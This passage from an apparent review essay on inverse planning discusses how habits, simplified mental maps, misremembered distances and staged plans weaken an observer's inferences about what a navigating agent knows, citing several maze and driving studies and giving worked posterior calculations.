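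0.1 × 0.953 / (0.1 × 0.953 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.731) = 0.22.

An observer who ignores the possibility that the agent guessed would put the probability that it knew about the alley at 1. That observer would also predict the agent's next trips badly. An agent that guessed right about this block probably expects an alley in the next one too, but a prior that treats passages as independent can't represent that expectation.

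*Cognitive maps are generative programs* (Kryven, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) studied how repeated structure affects planning. Thirty people searched 21 grid mazes for a hidden exit, and the analysis covered 20 of the mazes. A search counted as modular if the person finished one repeated unit of the maze before moving to the nearest remaining one. The researchers chose mazes in which an optimal planner and a planner with a limited horizon would each have at most a 25% chance of searching this way. People's searches were still highly modular. A model that plans once for each kind of unit and reuses the plan predicted their decisions significantly better than either of those planners.

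The planner in this model is given the layout of the walls, and only the exit's location is uncertain. The experiment is therefore evidence that people reuse plans, while *Map Induction* is better evidence that they expect unseen areas to repeat. Participants also earned nothing extra for short searches, so they had little reason to avoid an orderly search. Still, a person who finishes a unit before leaving it may walk past a doorway that an optimal searcher would take, and an observer who assumes optimal search would conclude that the person hadn't noticed the doorway.

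### Leaving out what they have seen

People also leave things out of their plans that are in plain view. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, model a planner that first decides which obstacles to consider. It plans as if the others didn't exist, then has to carry out the plan in the real maze. The value of a simplified map is

value = outcome of the plan in the real maze − number of obstacles considered.

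The penalty for considering an obstacle is 1, the same as for taking a step. In the blocked alley, ignoring the blockage wastes 6 steps, so the ideal planner considers it. If the agent would meet the blockage after a quarter of a step, ignoring it wastes only half a step, so the ideal planner leaves it out. The agent then walks up to a blockage it has already seen, and an observer wrongly infers that it thought the alley was open.

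In the first experiment, 161 people crossed 12 mazes with seven obstacles in each, all visible from the start. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model divided the 84 obstacles into those a good planner would probably consider and those it would probably ignore, and this division predicted which ones people reported being aware of (p = 0.0000016).

Awareness ratings are an indirect measure, so Ho and colleagues also tested memory. In one version, 78 people had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just crossed. As the model predicted, people tended to remember obstacles that were far from the best route but important for choosing it. Two control groups did no planning. One group of 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, and another group of 80 followed a marked path. The model still helped explain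 the planners' memory after Ho and colleagues accounted for the results of both groups.

A good simplification rarely misleads an observer, because it mostly leaves out things that don't affect the route, but a bad one can. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver that tends to ignore ice, on a small grid with cones, parked cars and ice patches. The driver crosses the ice because it leaves the ice out of its plan. They then applied a standard method to 100 of its trips. This method assumes that the driver pays attention to everything, and it explains the behaviour by fitting an unknown reward for driving on ice, along with levels of noise. The best-fitting driver was noisier than the original, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and mostly used one of two ice patches that the original had used about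 equally.

Their own method infers the bias instead. With 125 trips from each of 1,000 simulated drivers, it recovered biases about ice and cones well, but biases about parked cars less well, because the penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers attend to parked cars whatever their bias. In a more realistic simulator, the method needed 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving.

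These tests used no human drivers, and the method assumes that the driver's rewards are known. It also attributes every failure to account for something to inattention. A driver that ignores the ice would behave the same as one that doesn't know about it, so on a map with unfamiliar parts, the method could make the opposite mistake of treating ignorance as inattention.

### Knowing the paths but not the distances

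People who have learned an area by walking through it may not realise that two places are close together, even when an observer with a street plan can see it at once. In *Probing the Invariant Structure of Spatial Knowledge*, Ericson and Warren tested what people learn this way by having 72 participants, in six groups of 12, walk through virtual hedge mazes to find ten objects. In the "Elastic Maze", four corridors were 3 metres longer on every other visit, but none of the participants in that maze reported noticing.

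When participants had to walk through the maze to an object, they chose the correct corridor at least 97% of the time, in both the elastic and the ordinary maze. They did much worse when the walls vanished and they had to walk straight to the object. In the ordinary maze, the directions one person chose for the same target varied by about 38 degrees. If a target is 10 metres away, someone who walks that distance 38 degrees off course ends up 6.5 metres from it.

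The stretched corridors show what people had learned about distance. Inside the maze, participants' estimates of how far to walk shifted about two thirds of the way towards the average of the short and long positions. Their straight-line shortcuts to the same objects did not shift this way. Ericson and Warren conclude that spatial knowledge resembles a graph of places and paths labelled with rough local distances and angles, which people don't combine into a consistent map. Participants spent only about two and a half hours in the maze, but Ericson and Warren point out that people who had spent much longer learning real places made similarly variable judgments.

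This partly helps with inferring knowledge, because the methods here already represent a map as a graph and infer separately whether the agent knows each passage. But they usually assume the agent has the right length for every passage it knows. If an agent knows the alley but remembers its length as 8 instead of 4, it will choose the same routes as if it remembered the length correctly but disliked the alley as much as 4 extra units of length.

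An optimistic planner with an accurate metric map would try an unexplored gap between two streets it knows are close together. A person with only a graph may know both streets well and never think of crossing between them. The observer could then wrongly infer that the person believes the gap is blocked.

### Planning in stages

People often plan a trip as a few large stages, such as getting to the station and going on from there. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models this by letting the agent choose between single steps and ready-made routes to familiar places. In the paper's example, a taxi driver who knows the way to work drives there first, even when the passenger's destination is next door and a direct route would be shorter.

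Cundy and Filan tested two methods on five trips by a simulated driver of this kind, whose preferences were one of about 6.7 million possibilities. A method that allowed for stages, without knowing which ones the driver used, assigned the true preferences a probability of 0.55. A standard method assigned them less than 0.03. In a related test, the probability that the standard method assigned to the true preferences fell as it was given more trips, as with the habitual walkers above. Both methods infer preferences, but if the goal were to infer what the driver knew, the same detours would suggest that the driver didn't know the direct route.

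Another test used data from Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. The task was to tell a player's target from a random page at the same distance, given the clicks so far. When the model included ready-made routes to frequently visited pages, such as "United States" and "Europe", accuracy rose from 62% to 66%, a small gain on a task where guessing gets 50%.

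The best fit had about 150 of these pages. Cundy and Filan suggest that a typical player may know one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly. This suggestion also relies on a planning model to infer what players know. Players might instead head for popular pages as a general strategy, because those pages have many links, without knowing their topics especially well.

### What the remedies cost

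Structured priors let the observer represent an agent that expects blocks to resemble each other, but they make sampling harder. For example, a prior over five similar blocks might give a probability of 0.49 to the agent expecting an alley in all of them and 0.49 to it expecting none, with the remaining 0.02 split equally among the other 30 combinations. If the trip has no bearing on these alleys, a chain that changes one block at a time accepts the first step away from "all" only about once in 735 tries, so it needs proposals that change the whole pattern at once. Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem by using environments small enough to calculate the posterior exactly. Kryven and colleagues used GPT-4 to write a few short programs that approximately reproduce each map.

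**Fitting the noise parameter** is the easiest remedy. With β = 0.23 instead of 1, softmax choice makes an agent that knows the alley take the main road a third of the time, so the posterior for "unaware" is 0.75, which is correct for an agent with the habit. But noise and habit predict different choices on other trips. The library is 4 away by the alley and 20 by the main road, so the noisy agent would take the main road there with probability 0.024, whereas the true probability is 0.30 if the habit applies there too. The fitted model then gives "unaware" a posterior of 0.98 when it should be 0.77.

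**Comparing several planners** by how well they predict can reveal this kind of misfit, and switching between simple planners worked well in Pöppel and Kopp's mazes. Each extra planner adds computing time, and a flexible one also needs data. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions*, describe this trade-off for choices between gambles. Psychologists' and economists' models mostly beat standard machine learning when there were 90 training problems, but with about 10,000, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing theory. A mixture of classic theories did as well as the network with far less data.

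The most useful data for inferring knowledge come from people who we are sure know the map, because ignorance can't explain their detours. Measuring the one-in-three rate on the alley map with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 90 independent trips by these people.

Repeated trips by the same person distinguish ignorance of the alley from occasional lapses, but the person may discover the alley between trips, and a permanent habit of taking the main road looks like ignorance on every ordinary trip. Closing the main road for a day would help more, because a person who knows the alley can go straight to it, while one who doesn't has to search or ask.

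### Why a flexible planner leaves less evidence

A route is evidence of ignorance only to the extent that an agent with the knowledge would have been unlikely to take it. Habits, simplified maps, misremembered lengths and stages all give a knowledgeable agent more reasons to take the main road. The table groups them into a single probability that something other than softmax choice sends it there:

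| Probability of another reason for the main road | P(main road), if the agent knows the alley | Posterior for "unaware" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.875 |
| 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 0.524 | 0.656 |
| 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 |

Not knowing this probability weakens the observer's inference more over repeated trips. Suppose each person has their own fixed rate, and the observer considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Ten trips by the main road then give a posterior of 0.91 for "unaware", compared with 0.99998 if the observer knows that the rate is 0.3. The posterior is lower because the ten trips are also evidence of a strong habit.

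If people really do have these other reasons, 0.955 was never justified, and the lower figures are not a fault of the flexible planner. But a planner that allows for reasons people don't have discards real evidence. In the last row, a knowledgeable agent always has some reason to take the main road, so the posterior equals the prior. This parallels Armstrong and Mindermann's result that an observer who will consider any planner can't infer preferences from behaviour.
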